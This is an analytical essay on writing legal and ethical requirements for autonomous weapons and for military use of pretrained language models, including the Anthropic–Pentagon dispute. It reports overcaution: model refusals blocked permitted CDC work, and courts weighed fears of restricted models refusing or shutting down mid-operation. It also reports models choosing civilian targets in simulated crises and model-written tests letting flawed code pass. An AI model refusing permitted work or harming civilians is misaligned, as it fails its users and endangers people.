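A drone that loses points for hitting a farmer's van can win them back by hitting more tanks. The law of war allows no such exchange, because deliberately attacking a civilian is a crime however well the rest of the battle goes. The law sets three main rules for an attack. Distinction requires attackers to aim only at fighters and military objects. Proportionality forbids attacks expected to cause civilian harm that would be excessive compared with the direct military advantage anticipated. Precaution requires attackers to do what is feasible to check the target and spare civilians, and to call off an attack if they learn that it would be unlawful. The United States never ratified the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions that states these rules most fully, but it accepts the principles as binding.

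An engineer can turn parts of the law into requirements. The depot gun can have a classifier that separates attacking drones from toys, a second camera to check the first, and a button that stops the gun. But the law gives no permitted false-alarm rate, since a soldier who makes an honest and reasonable mistake has not broken the rule of distinction. It also gives no figure for "excessive".

Suppose a drone is flying over a village market toward an army depot, and debris from shooting it down has a one-in-fifty chance of killing somebody. Most commanders would probably fire if the drone were heading for a fuel tank with forty soldiers beside it, but they probably should not if it were heading for an empty shed. The gun's radar shows the same drone in both cases, so the gun would also need data on what is in the depot that night and how badly the army needs it. Somebody would still have to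 weigh that against a villager's life.

Armies do set thresholds for expected civilian deaths, but they use them to decide who must approve a strike. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, as Michael Gordon reported in *The New York Times* that July, American commanders needed the defence secretary's approval for any air strike likely to kill more than 30 civilians. They proposed more than 50 such strikes, and he approved them all. A strike expected to kill five people for a trivial gain could still be unlawful, so an engineer who copied "30" into a weapon's software would have mistaken a rule about who approves a strike for permission to carry it out.

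### When the lawyers arrive

The 1977 protocol requires a state that studies, develops, buys or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. The United States reviews its weapons under its own policy. The 2023 Department of Defense directive requires autonomous weapons that need senior approval to have a preliminary legal review before formal development and a completed legal review before fielding.

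In most programmes, formal development begins after the preliminary design review, where engineers present the basic design. By then somebody has usually approved figures such as the depot gun's 95%. A lawyer who objects then can still get the requirement changed, but the sponsor would have to reopen an approved document and the contractor might have to redo part of the design. By the second review the gun has been built, and the cheapest remedy is to limit its use, such as by banning its placement within a kilometre of houses.

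For most weapons the late start does little harm. A lawyer can approve a rifle because soldiers are able to use it lawfully, and leave the choice of target to them. In the depot gun, the training pictures and the decision threshold determine much of that choice. Letendre, a military lawyer and dean at the US Air Force Academy, argues in *Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2020) that engineers therefore have to build legal requirements in from the beginning. She wants commanders to bring lawyers and engineers together when they develop the requirements, since the commander will remain legally responsible for how troops use the weapon. She suggests that the lawyers ask, for example, how the system's autonomy changes with its mission and surroundings, and how anyone has tested that. She published a companion article for engineers in the proceedings of a drone conference, because few engineers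 read law reviews.

### What the Pentagon's directive demands

The directive requires that a weapon's design leave room for "appropriate levels of human judgment" whenever troops use force, a basic requirement that the 2023 version kept from the 2012 original. It does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each shot. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, an analysis of the 2012 version by the Washington think tank CSIS, says the phrase "human in the loop" never appeared in Pentagon policy.

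Some of its more specific demands would convert fairly easily into lines of a specification. The lines for the depot gun below are invented.

| What the directive demands | A possible line for the depot gun | What remains undecided |
|---|---|---|
| The weapon completes engagements within the time and area that commanders and operators intend, or else stops or asks for more input | "The gun shall fire only within the hours and sector that the operator has entered" | Whether an object inside the sector is a threat |
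| Trained operators can switch functions off | "The gun shall cease firing within one second of the operator's command" | How an operator watching four depots will know when to give it |
| The design and manner of use account for risks to non-targets | "The gun shall not fire if debris would fall inside the marked village boundary" | How much risk is acceptable to a farmer outside the boundary |
| Programmers can quickly correct unintended behaviour | "The contractor shall deliver a correction within 48 hours of a report" | Who decides that the behaviour was unintended |

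The demand about intentions is the hardest to write down, because engineers finish the software before anyone knows who will command the gun or where. The requirement can only call for controls that let a future commander enter part of an intention. Hours and boundaries are easy to enter, but an intention such as "keep the depot supplying troops without hurting anyone in the village" is hard to enter.

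The directive also requires designers to minimise the probability and consequences of failures. It defines this as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still meeting mission objectives, not as avoiding all risk by never engaging a target. It sets no acceptable level. The under secretary for research and engineering is responsible for overseeing minimum standards of risk and reliability.

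The under secretary for research, the under secretary for policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development. A second review is required before fielding, with the under secretary for acquisition replacing the one for research. The deputy secretary can waive both reviews in urgent cases.

The depot gun would probably be exempt from both. The directive exempts autonomous weapons that defend a fixed site with people in it against sudden or massed attacks, as long as an operator supervises them and they target equipment rather than people. The exemption probably reflects decades of experience with such guns. But the demand to account for risks to non-targets, which comes closest to covering the village, is part of the senior officials' review. The gun would still need realistic testing and a legal review, but no under secretary would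 have to consider the risk to the villagers. Moving the gun from a desert to a village would not by itself end the exemption, because it would still be defending a depot.

Stumborg, Roh and Rosen (2021) wrote in *Dimensions of Autonomous Decision-making*, a study by the research organisation CNA, that nobody had put forward a weapon that needed the senior review since the directive first appeared in 2012. One reason may be that some Pentagon leaders saw the review as a bureaucratic barrier to autonomous systems, as Lawfare describes. The 2023 revision added a flow chart and a working group to help programmes through the process. Experts told Breaking Defense (2023) that the changes made the procedure clearer without imposing major new limits, while Human Rights Watch (2023) found shortcomings similar to those of the first version.

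### The order to rewrite it

In March 2026 the Congressional Research Service (2026) still gave January 2023 as the date of the directive's latest revision. On 5 June the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days (by 3 September) and to review it every year after that. The update could change any of the rules above.

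The memorandum calls for military AI that is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and that respects the chain of command. It defines "steerability" as the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour so that the system pursues a given set of objectives. This is useful, but it does not correct objectives that are wrong, so a perfectly steerable depot gun could still fire at toys.

Much of the argument over the update concerns what it should cover. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the definition of an autonomous weapon should include the software that assigns targets as well as the drone. If a program picks out a truck and sends a drone to hit it, officials who examine only the drone will miss the choice that matters, which is the selection of the truck. For a requirements writer, the broader definition would subject the program's priority table to the same testing and approval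 as the weapon. Tan argues for updating the existing definitions rather than overhauling them. Some Democrats in Congress fear that the administration wants to weaken safety procedures and human input, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*.

### The plan for responsible AI

In February 2020 the Pentagon adopted five principles under which AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. A June 2022 strategy aimed to include these principles in requirements, including those that the joint council approved. A sponsor would then have had to address them before a programme could proceed, much as the cancelled 2005 memorandum had intended for weapon safety.

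The principles differ in how easily they become requirements. "Governable" includes being able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. A contractor can build that shutoff, and a tester can time it. "Responsible" requires people to exercise "appropriate levels of judgment and care" without specifying what levels are appropriate. The 2023 directive required the research under secretary and the Pentagon's chief AI officer to formulate "concrete, testable requirements" for the principles and the strategy. That November, the AI officer's staff published a toolkit of questions and assessments for project teams.

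The abolition of JCIDS in August 2025 removed the joint approval process that the strategy was meant to work through. The directive still required testable requirements, but no office outside a service now had to check that its documents contained any. In January 2026 the Pentagon decided that vendors must accept "any lawful use" of their models. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, that order implied that the department would reassess earlier restraints. The June memorandum then cancelled its predecessor, National Security Memorandum 25, and the attached guidance. The new memorandum kept testing, reliability and accountability among its aims but did not restate the five principles.

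The Pentagon never settled how a principle becomes a contract requirement. Researchers have tried several methods, and each leaves a different part of the judgement to people.

### Coded rules

The roboticist Ronald Arkin proposed the most direct method, an "ethical governor", in his 2009 book *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Systems*. The governor is a program that sits between a weapon's targeting software and its trigger. It checks each proposed attack against two sets of coded constraints. The first set contains prohibitions from the law of war, such as a ban on attacking a hospital, and the second contains obligations to attack certain targets, which come from the mission and the rules of engagement. The governor allows the attack only if no prohibition applies and at least one obligation covers the target.

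The system then searches the available weapons, aiming patterns and release points for a combination that is likely to destroy the target with as little harm to civilians as possible. If no combination is acceptable, the weapon does not fire.

*Towards Reliably Ethical Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a more recent paper by Arkin, Wagner and colleagues, reuses one of Arkin's test cases. A drone has permission to attack enemy soldiers, small convoys and tanks inside marked zones. It finds a convoy in one of the zones, with a hospital close by to the west, a block of flats to the north and a parked taxi to the south. The convoy is a permitted target, so the governor has to find a way to hit it that spares the buildings and, if possible, the taxi.

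The weapon does not fire unless somebody permits the attack, and no reward for destroying the convoy can outweigh a prohibition, as it could if the ban were only a penalty. A reviewer can also read the constraints. But the governor relies on other software to recognise the hospital. To decide whether the remaining harm is acceptable, it also needs a number for how much the convoy matters and how many civilian deaths that would justify. An engineer or an officer has to choose that number because the law does not specify one.

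Legal rules can also change meaning when they are turned into code. Arkin and colleagues summarise proportionality as avoiding more force than the objective requires, but the legal test compares the expected civilian harm with the military advantage. A small bomb may be the least force that will stop a truck, and still be unlawful if the truck is beside a full school bus. Arkin's governor does count civilian harm, but a programmer working only from the summary could omit the comparison.

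### Questions and scores

Stumborg and colleagues at CNA went through hundreds of documents by supporters and opponents of autonomous weapons and collected 565 "risk elements", things that might go wrong when a machine takes over a decision. They wrote each one as a question and sorted the questions into 13 groups. One group concerns people and objects that the law protects, another concerns whether testing represents the complexity of real operations, and another concerns whether a human stays legally accountable at every moment.

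A requirements writer can turn such a question into a "shall" statement. For the depot gun, "Can the operator stop an attack in time?" might become "The operator shall be able to stop an attack up to one second before firing". The study's aim was to turn ethical principles into contractual obligations that testers could measure. A commander can also use the questions as a checklist before an operation.

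A list like this would very likely have caught the missing village, because somebody would have had to answer a question about protected people. It helps much less with the answer, because somebody still has to choose the one second. Statements written one at a time can also conflict, as Middleton's rules for the jamming vehicle did, and 565 statements make 159,330 pairs to check. One statement might require the operator to confirm every target, while another requires the gun to stop twenty drones in half a minute.

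The study also recommended a mandatory key performance parameter for the "presence of ethical use enablers", meaning features that make lawful and ethical use possible. This would have given ethics the same standing as energy or survivability. But the parameter would measure only whether the features are present, so a gun with a stop button, a log and a trained operator could meet it and still fire at a toy.

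DARPA's ASIMOV programme (Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values) investigates how ready a particular weapon is for a particular mission. It aims to develop benchmarks for the ethical difficulty of a task and for a machine's ability to handle it. Arkin and colleagues used its funding to develop one method, which starts with the claim that the weapon acts ethically. Nobody can prove that claim directly, so they divide it into claims about each of the Pentagon's five principles, then divide those until each is small enough to check against evidence, such as a drone's sensor data from a simulation.

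Their score combines the difficulty of the mission, the capability of the weapon, and the weapon's behaviour in many simulated variants of the mission. The first two are fixed before the trials, and the capability score draws on design and test records. Each of the five principles receives a number, sometimes with a letter. Zero means that the proposed use is illegal, 1 means that it just meets the legal minimum as a military lawyer defines it, and higher numbers indicate a percentage improvement on that minimum. The letters mark ethical abilities beyond what the law requires, such as deliberately accepting some disadvantage to reduce civilian deaths.

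Scoring the mission separately from the weapon improves on a single detection rate. A commander could see that the same drone is ready for a convoy in the desert but not for one beside a hospital. But the scale starts from the lawyer's view of what is legal, so a person has to judge what counts as excessive before anything is measured. The result also depends on which variants the simulator generates. If none of them has an ambulance pulling up as the drone releases its bomb, a drone that would ignore ambulances loses no points for it. One of the letters stands for assurance about the justice of the war itself, and it is hard to see how that could be a property of a drone.

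A more recent idea is to let lawyers write the rules and have a computer check them before every action. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) propose registering each AI system to an identified legal person and attaching legal documents that software evaluates while the system runs. Those documents could take account of the law currently in force, and revoking them would end the system's authority to act. For defence, they propose treating the mission plan as such a document, under an accountable officer. A rule of engagement like "no firing north of the road" could then be a clause that the computer checks before each shot, and a commander could change it overnight without retraining the system. This is still a proposal, and Blycha and colleagues list empirical validation among the open questions. Clauses that depend on a position are also easier to check than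 one like "no excessive harm", which would need another program to interpret it and so bring back the problem that the governor had.

### Who has to judge, and when

Supporters of building the law into a machine can point out that soldiers break it too, out of fear, anger or exhaustion. Arkin has long argued that a machine, which need not fire first to save itself, might behave better than people in some narrow situations. If he is right, refusing to build such a machine would lead to more civilian deaths.

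The International Committee of the Red Cross and many governments reply that the law places its duties on people, who have to judge an attack in its actual circumstances. With an autonomous weapon, a person makes that judgement when switching it on, and may not know what it will strike, or exactly when and where. The longer the weapon runs, the less reliable that judgement becomes. The depot's operator may correctly judge at dusk that the fields are empty, without knowing that a wedding party will cross them at ten.

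In 2021 the Red Cross therefore recommended banning autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects users cannot sufficiently predict. It recommended limiting the duration, area and scale of use of all others, and restricting where they are used, for example to places without civilians. The village would count against the depot gun under this last limit. The American directive, however, exempts the gun from senior review because it is defensive and stays in one place.

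Letendre partly agrees with both camps. She wants the law built into the design from the start because people, not machines, must assess and apply it. The system therefore has to give those people what they need, such as boundaries, time limits, clear displays and a way to stop it. The two camps disagree most about proportionality. A machine can compare a number for expected civilian harm with one for military advantage faster than any officer can, but whoever chose those numbers made the judgement months earlier, without seeing whether the target was near civilians at a market or a wedding.

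Many campaigners and governments call for "meaningful human control". Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, object that the phrase has no universal definition or common technical standards, so engineers can't build to it. UN experts have moved to "context-appropriate human judgement and control", and the Pentagon's "appropriate levels of human judgment" is no more exact.

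A vague phrase can still lead to exact requirements. Hepworth and colleagues list four elements that most definitions share: trained and informed operators, a real chance to intervene, predictable and well-tested behaviour, and accountability throughout the system's life. The time available to intervene can be calculated for the depot gun. If a drone flies at 150 kilometres an hour, and the gun detects it at 2 kilometres and fires at 1 kilometre, the operator has 24 seconds to intervene. If twenty drones arrive together, the operator has 1.2 seconds for each. A requirement for ten seconds per target would be testable, but the gun would fail it in the attack it was bought to stop. A better definition would not solve this problem, because giving the operator more time for each target means the gun can engage fewer drones.

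Hepworth and colleagues also make this point and add that an enemy may jam the link that control depends on. They propose "meaningful human command" instead. They model it on mission command, in which a superior states the purpose and the acceptable risk and trusts subordinates to work out the rest. A machine would act on its own within the commander's intent.

This suits soldiers because they share training and experience with the commander, and the proposal is weakest where it relies on machines having the same. The paper's comparison of mission-command principles marks mutual trust as not applicable to machines, and understanding, intent, orders and initiative as "Yes and No". It marks risk acceptance as a plain yes, on the grounds that machines can quantify risk. But even if a machine calculates the villagers' risk correctly, somebody still has to say how much of it is acceptable. Commander's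 intent is also much shorter than a specification, so the software would have to fill in more of the meaning itself. Human command may be a good description of how officers will want to use capable machines, but it gives a requirements writer less to test than the four elements of human control do.

Governments have discussed international rules for autonomous weapons since 2014 under a UN treaty, the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, and a group of government experts has worked on a text. Many governments want binding rules, but the United States and Russia have resisted them. The 2023 directive requires legal reviewers to check a weapon against all applicable international law, so if the United States joined a new treaty, they would have to check the depot gun against it. A nonbinding text would affect the gun only if the Pentagon adopted it as policy or the army wrote it into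 the requirement.

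## What changes when the military buys a model that is already trained?

The depot gun's contractor received a requirement and then trained software to meet it. A general-purpose language model is trained before the army's requirement arrives. Its maker trains it on an enormous amount of text, then trains it further to answer in some ways and to refuse certain requests. Officials can therefore use the requirement only to choose among finished models and decide what to add.

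The military can add conditions to a trained model by paying for further training, writing terms into the contract, putting standing instructions in front of every request (a system prompt), or limiting which data and controls the model can access. The person using the model then gives it an order.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes some of these layers in Claude, a model made by Anthropic. The Pentagon has used a version called Claude Gov since March 2025.

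| Layer | Commercial Claude | Claude Gov |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Anthropic trains the model to follow human values and intentions | Anthropic supplies dedicated models for national security users |
| Monitoring | Safeguards detect activity that Anthropic considers harmful and sometimes intervene | A monitor records risk scores, but cannot intervene, and Anthropic cannot see the scores |
| Usage policy | Users agree to a list of prohibited uses | The list is shorter and allows, for example, offensive cyber operations; Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing it |

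The usage policy can forbid something that the model would readily do, and training can make the model refuse something that the contract allows. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the commercial model and found that it refused some requests. The agency studies dangerous germs, so it presumably has good reasons to ask questions that a maker would not want its model to answer for a stranger. Anthropic worked with the government and its partners to let the agency use the model in a way that suited its work.

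### What the Pentagon asks of a finished model

In a strategy memorandum of 9 January 2026, the Department of War (2026) set two conditions that concern a model's values. Contracts for AI services had to include standard "any lawful use" language within 180 days, because Hegseth wanted models without usage policies that might limit lawful military applications. The Pentagon's chief AI office also had 90 days to set benchmarks for "model objectivity", which would become a primary criterion for buying models. Hegseth wanted to exclude models with ideological "tuning" that interferes with "objectively truthful responses to user prompts".

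The contract phrase "any lawful use" limits what the vendor may forbid, but does not specify how the model must behave. A tester could turn it into a behavioural requirement by asking military lawyers to write 1,000 requests, 900 lawful and 100 unlawful. The tester would then count how many of the 900 the model refuses and how many of the 100 it carries out. The phrase covers only the 900, so a model that carried out all 1,000 requests would still comply. The lawyers would also find many requests hard to classify. For example, "List the ten trucks most likely to be carrying ammunition" could be part of a lawful strike or an unlawful one.

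Testers can partly check a model's objectivity by asking factual questions with known answers. They can also ask matched pairs of questions that differ in one politically loaded detail, such as which country's troops are accused of a massacre, and see whether the model's standard of evidence changes. These methods work less well when a planner asks how many civilian deaths would be acceptable to destroy a bridge. No answer to that is objectively true, and officers may disagree about whether a given answer reflects ideological tuning or respect for the law.

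*Governance as a "Blocker"*, a legal commentary on the Department of War memorandum, criticises the objectivity criterion as undefined and argues that the "any lawful use" term shifts responsibility for managing risk to the government. R Street Institute's *Tech leader* quotes a critic, Dalton, who called 90 days "unrealistic" for writing objectivity benchmarks. The shift in responsibility may be acceptable, since the government has military lawyers and answers to voters. But the government then needs people who can find out what a model does, yet the memorandum lists testing and certification among the areas where officials should remove "blockers". A board that meets monthly can waive any requirement that is not in statute.

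Hegseth also wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment here means how well a model's behaviour matches what people intend. His comparison, like the depot gun's decision threshold, weighs one kind of error against another, but he gives no number, so a tester cannot tell from it how many wrongful attacks would be too many.

The memorandum also calls for the Pentagon to deploy the latest models within 30 days of their public release. Testers can put thousands of written questions to a model in a day, but testing it on a drone requires flights. At 20 flights a day, they could complete 600 in 30 days. Even if none failed, they could show with 95% confidence only that the system is at least 99.5% reliable.

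In June the president ordered the armed forces to speed up their use of AI (Weaver, 2026, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*). His memorandum demands steerable AI, which a tester could check by giving a model opposite objectives in the same scenario and seeing whether its plans change to match. But objectivity requires some answers to stay the same whatever the user wants. If a planner tells the model to favour a strike, its plan should change, but its estimate of how many people live near the target should not. A specification for a steerable and objective model would therefore have to list which outputs a user may influence.

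### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon had always excluded two uses of Claude: mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a platform that gives Pentagon staff access to AI models, and the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions. Anthropic dropped most but kept those two. On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept "all lawful uses", and Amodei refused.

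Anthropic argued partly that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the harm a mistake might do. Amodei wrote to the Pentagon that the company's proposals came from knowing how its models behave, including their "edge cases, and failure modes", and that he was not second-guessing the Pentagon's military expertise. The company also argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, so "lawful" would be too weak a limit. It also said that giving up its limits on these uses would contradict its founding purpose. Amodei accepted that military decisions belong to the Pentagon, and offered to help it move to another supplier.

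The government argued that a supplier should not control how the armed forces use a lawful tool. Hegseth told Anthropic that other vendors would never hold "any veto power" over the department. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, said the company's leaders had told him in December that officials would have to call in real time to request an exception to one of the limits. An officer in the middle of an operation could reasonably find that intolerable. Michael also feared that Anthropic might alter or disable the model during a war. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement for a think tank that supports the government's position, Thayer (2026) wrote that a company may decline the government's business but creates operational uncertainty if it reserves control over lawful military uses.

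The Pentagon denied wanting either of the excluded uses. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* quotes its spokesman, Sean Parnell, as saying that mass surveillance of Americans is illegal and that the department did not want autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement". But the 2023 directive allows weapons that select and engage targets by themselves if they meet its conditions. Anthropic's term would apparently have kept Claude out of such weapons, making it stricter than the Pentagon's own policy.

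On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. In early March Hegseth formally designated the company a supply-chain risk under two laws meant to protect the military from suppliers whose products could endanger its systems. The day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael wrote to Amodei about a draft contract, "I think we are very close here."

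On 27 August Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California struck down the designation made under one of these laws. That law covers the risk that an adversary may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. Lin found no reason to expect sabotage and concluded that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it. She also noted that the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Once the Pentagon has a model, Anthropic cannot alter it or shut it down. The Pentagon and outside cloud companies test each new model before approving it for use.

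The other designation rested on a 2018 law with a broader definition of risk. On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld that designation by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the majority read the law to cover the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product to deny its function, even with good motives. Anthropic had argued that it had no remote off switch. The judges answered that the company shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version, and that the Pentagon cannot rely on AI systems that stay "trapped in amber".

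The majority also observed that built-in restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (Defense News, 2026) reports that the judges took seriously the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail. They rejected the claim of retaliation, finding that the Pentagon had acted because it considered a contract term essential and Anthropic refused it. They left it to the president and Hegseth to balance the risks.

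Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, thought the law applied only to deceptive or subversive conduct. She wrote that it did not cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", and warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept Hegseth's demands or risk the same designation.

The two courts' accounts of the technology are compatible. Anthropic can't change a model it has delivered, but it decides much of how the next one will behave. The Pentagon's 30-day rule increases this influence by making the armed forces depend on the maker's latest training choices. A buyer that kept one model for ten years would avoid that dependence, but its model would soon be out of date.

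The court's reasoning about training applies to other makers too. A company that signs an "any lawful use" contract still trains its model to prefer some answers to others, and signing does not remove refusals the model has already learned. Likewise, Anthropic's usage policy could not physically prevent the Pentagon from using Claude in a weapon. Because the contract only sets out each side's rights, the Pentagon has to test the model to learn how it will behave.

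If officials fear that a model will refuse a task in the middle of an operation, they could write a requirement such as "The model shall complete at least 99.9% of the tasks in Annex B" and test every new version against it. No list of tasks can reveal every refusal, whether or not officials trust the company that made the model.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes Anthropic's argument that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought the full court would probably agree to rehear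 it, because it had reversed three major rulings in favour of the executive since 2018. The designation under the 2018 law remains in place. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) notes that the California ruling against the other designation was also still in effect after the appeals decision.

### When the objective arrives by voice

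A general-purpose model can also receive part of its objective during an operation. In January 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, opened a prize contest worth up to $100 million for an "orchestrator", software that would let a commander direct groups of drones in ordinary language. The Department of War memorandum includes a related project, Agent Network, to develop AI for managing battles "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the steps from finding a target to striking it. The planned Autonomous Warfare Command could become a major user of such software. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that officials want the command to start operating by October 2027.

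In such a system, one program turns the commander's speech into text, and a language model turns the text into a structured order that lists areas, times and permitted targets. Planning software divides the work among the drones, and each drone's own software controls its flight. The system's objective therefore depends partly on what the commander said shortly before.

Suppose the commander at the depot says, "Keep the road from the bridge clear until dawn, and stay away from the village." The model might produce an order like this:

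| What the commander said | What the model might order | What the model had to decide |
|---|---|---|
| "Keep the road from the bridge clear" | Patrol the road and attack military trucks | Whether "clear" means attacking trucks or only reporting them |
| "until dawn" | Stop at 6.10 | Whether dawn means first light or sunrise |
| "stay away from the village" | Do not fly within 500 metres of the nearest house | Whether drones may fire towards the village from farther away |

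Bloomberg reported in February 2026 that OpenAI, whose technology was part of one entry in the contest, would let its model turn spoken commands into digital instructions but not operate the drones or choose targets. Even with those limits, the model that translates the order at the depot determines whether "clear" gives permission to attack.

An order, like any contract, is incomplete. A staff officer fills the gaps by asking the commander or by knowing the commander's habits. A model can also ask, but questions take time and the commander may be busy.

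The written requirement still determines much of how the drones respond to orders. If nobody asked for a recogniser that can tell an army truck from a farm truck, the commander can't usefully tell the drones to attack only army trucks. The requirement can also set limits that no spoken order may override, such as a boundary around the village. It can specify whether the software should wait, ask for clarification or choose the most likely meaning when an order is ambiguous.

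The military can also require a read-back, in which the operator sees the structured order on a map and confirms it before any drone moves. A read-back might have helped the Patriot officer who, in 2003, ordered his launchers to "ready" without realising that one would fire at once.

There is little public evidence on how well language models follow rules of engagement. Toby Drinkall's *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) put three models through 90 simulated crises, and all three sometimes chose civilian objects as targets. The models included GPT-4o, which is now very old, so current ones may do much better. Drinkall measured what the models chose to attack, not whether they carried out a particular commander's intent.

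A buyer could test more directly whether a model identifies the intent behind an order. Officers could write 200 orders, put each into five different wordings, and agree on acceptable plans before they see the model's plans. If the plan changes when only the wording does, the model is not reliably identifying the intent. Some of the orders should conflict with the rules of engagement, so that the right response is to ask for clarification or refuse that part. The officers will probably disagree about which plans are acceptable for some orders, and the model's score on those orders means little.

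Even rare mistakes add up. If a headquarters gives 60 spoken orders a night through software that gets one in 200 wrong, it will have a wrong order about every three nights. If the operator notices nine in ten of these mistakes during the read-back, a wrong order will reach the drones about once a month. Hawley's work on Patriot crews suggests that operators may notice fewer.

### When AI writes the code

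Engineers can also use a language model earlier, to turn the text of a requirement into code. *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) describes a Pentagon instruction that took effect on 8 September 2026 and encourages this use of AI. Developers must treat AI-generated code as "unverified input" and put it through the same kinds of review and security testing as human-written code. A human must review and approve any AI-generated change to safety-critical or security-critical functions. Developers remain fully accountable for the result.

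Suppose an engineer gives a model Middleton's formation rules for the jamming vehicle. The model could write working code within minutes, but the rules contradict each other when the neighbouring vehicle halts, so the code has to favour one of them. A programmer who noticed this might call the programme office. A model might also point out the contradiction, especially if the engineer asked it to look for one. If it does not, the reviewer sees only tidy code and has to work out that it favours one conflicting rule over another.

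Under the instruction, reviewers look for logical errors and safety implications, so a careful reviewer could find the problem. But the human approval rule applies only to functions that someone has recognised as critical. A priority table or decision threshold may look like an ordinary setting, even though it determines what the depot gun shoots at.

Tests offer less protection if the model that wrote the code also writes them. A model that misreads a requirement when writing the code may misread it the same way when writing the test, and the code will then pass, as the Mark 14 torpedo did at Newport. Harper reports that developers must keep a record of the models, versions and significant datasets they used to generate or test software. An investigator could use that record to find out that one model had written both the code and the tests. A reviewer would learn more from a list of the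 ambiguous passages in the requirement, with the meaning the model chose for each and the name of the person who approved that choice.

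## How much of the blame belongs to the requirement?

When AI-written code implements a requirement incorrectly, an investigator could blame the model, the reviewer who approved the code or whoever wrote the requirement. The depot gun example suggests that whoever wrote the requirement was at fault, because the documents had left out the village before training began. But that example is invented, so we can't use it to judge how often this happens. Counts of real failures are better evidence, although most of them concern conventional software.

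### What the counts show

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, analysed 34 incidents in which industrial control systems had failed and assigned each a primary cause. It published the analysis in 1995 and kept it unchanged in the second edition of *Out of control* (2003). The percentages below come from FMLink's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe*, and the counts are calculated from them.

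| Primary cause | Incidents | Share | A similar fault in the depot gun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inadequate specification | 15 | 44% | Nobody sets a limit on false alarms |
| Changes after commissioning | 7 | 20% | The army adds a sixth type of drone without repeating the tests |
| Design and implementation | 5 | 15% | A programmer confuses feet with metres |
| Operation and maintenance | 5 | 15% | Nobody cleans the camera |
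| Installation and commissioning | 2 | 6% | The crew enters the village boundary wrongly |

Specification is by far the largest group, but 34 incidents is a small sample. Even if it were random, the true share could be anywhere from roughly 30% to 60%. HSE also chose its case studies to show that people could have prevented obvious defects. That probably raised specification's share, because a missing line in a specification is more likely to look obvious afterwards than a rare electronic fault.

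A larger study, *Analyzing Software Requirements Errors in Safety-Critical, Embedded Systems* (Lutz, 1993), examined 87 software errors from the Voyager spacecraft and 122 from Galileo, all with potentially significant or catastrophic effects. For each error, Lutz asked what was wrong in the program, what human mistake had led to it, and what flaw in the way people worked had made that mistake likely.

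In about half of the errors (52% on Voyager and 47% on Galileo), the software had the right function but did not behave as required. Lutz traced such errors mainly to people not recognising or understanding the requirement, rather than to bad programming. In nearly half of the errors with that cause, the requirement was missing altogether. When parts of the system failed to work together, the usual cause was poor communication between teams, often between programmers and systems engineers.

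Engineers found all of these errors during late testing, so none of them caused an accident. Requirements errors tend to make up a large share of what late testing finds, because programmers have already caught many of their own mistakes. But this should be just as true of the errors that didn't threaten safety, and Lutz found that those came more often from the design phase. So the timing of the tests doesn't explain why the dangerous errors tended to come from the requirements.

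The most recent of these counts, Prokop's *Historical Aerospace Software Errors Categorized to Influence Fault Tolerance*, covers 55 incidents between 1962 and 2023, nine in ten of them in aerospace. Prokop judged that adding missing code could have averted 22 of the 55 (40%), and attributed only 10 (18%) to ordinary programming mistakes.

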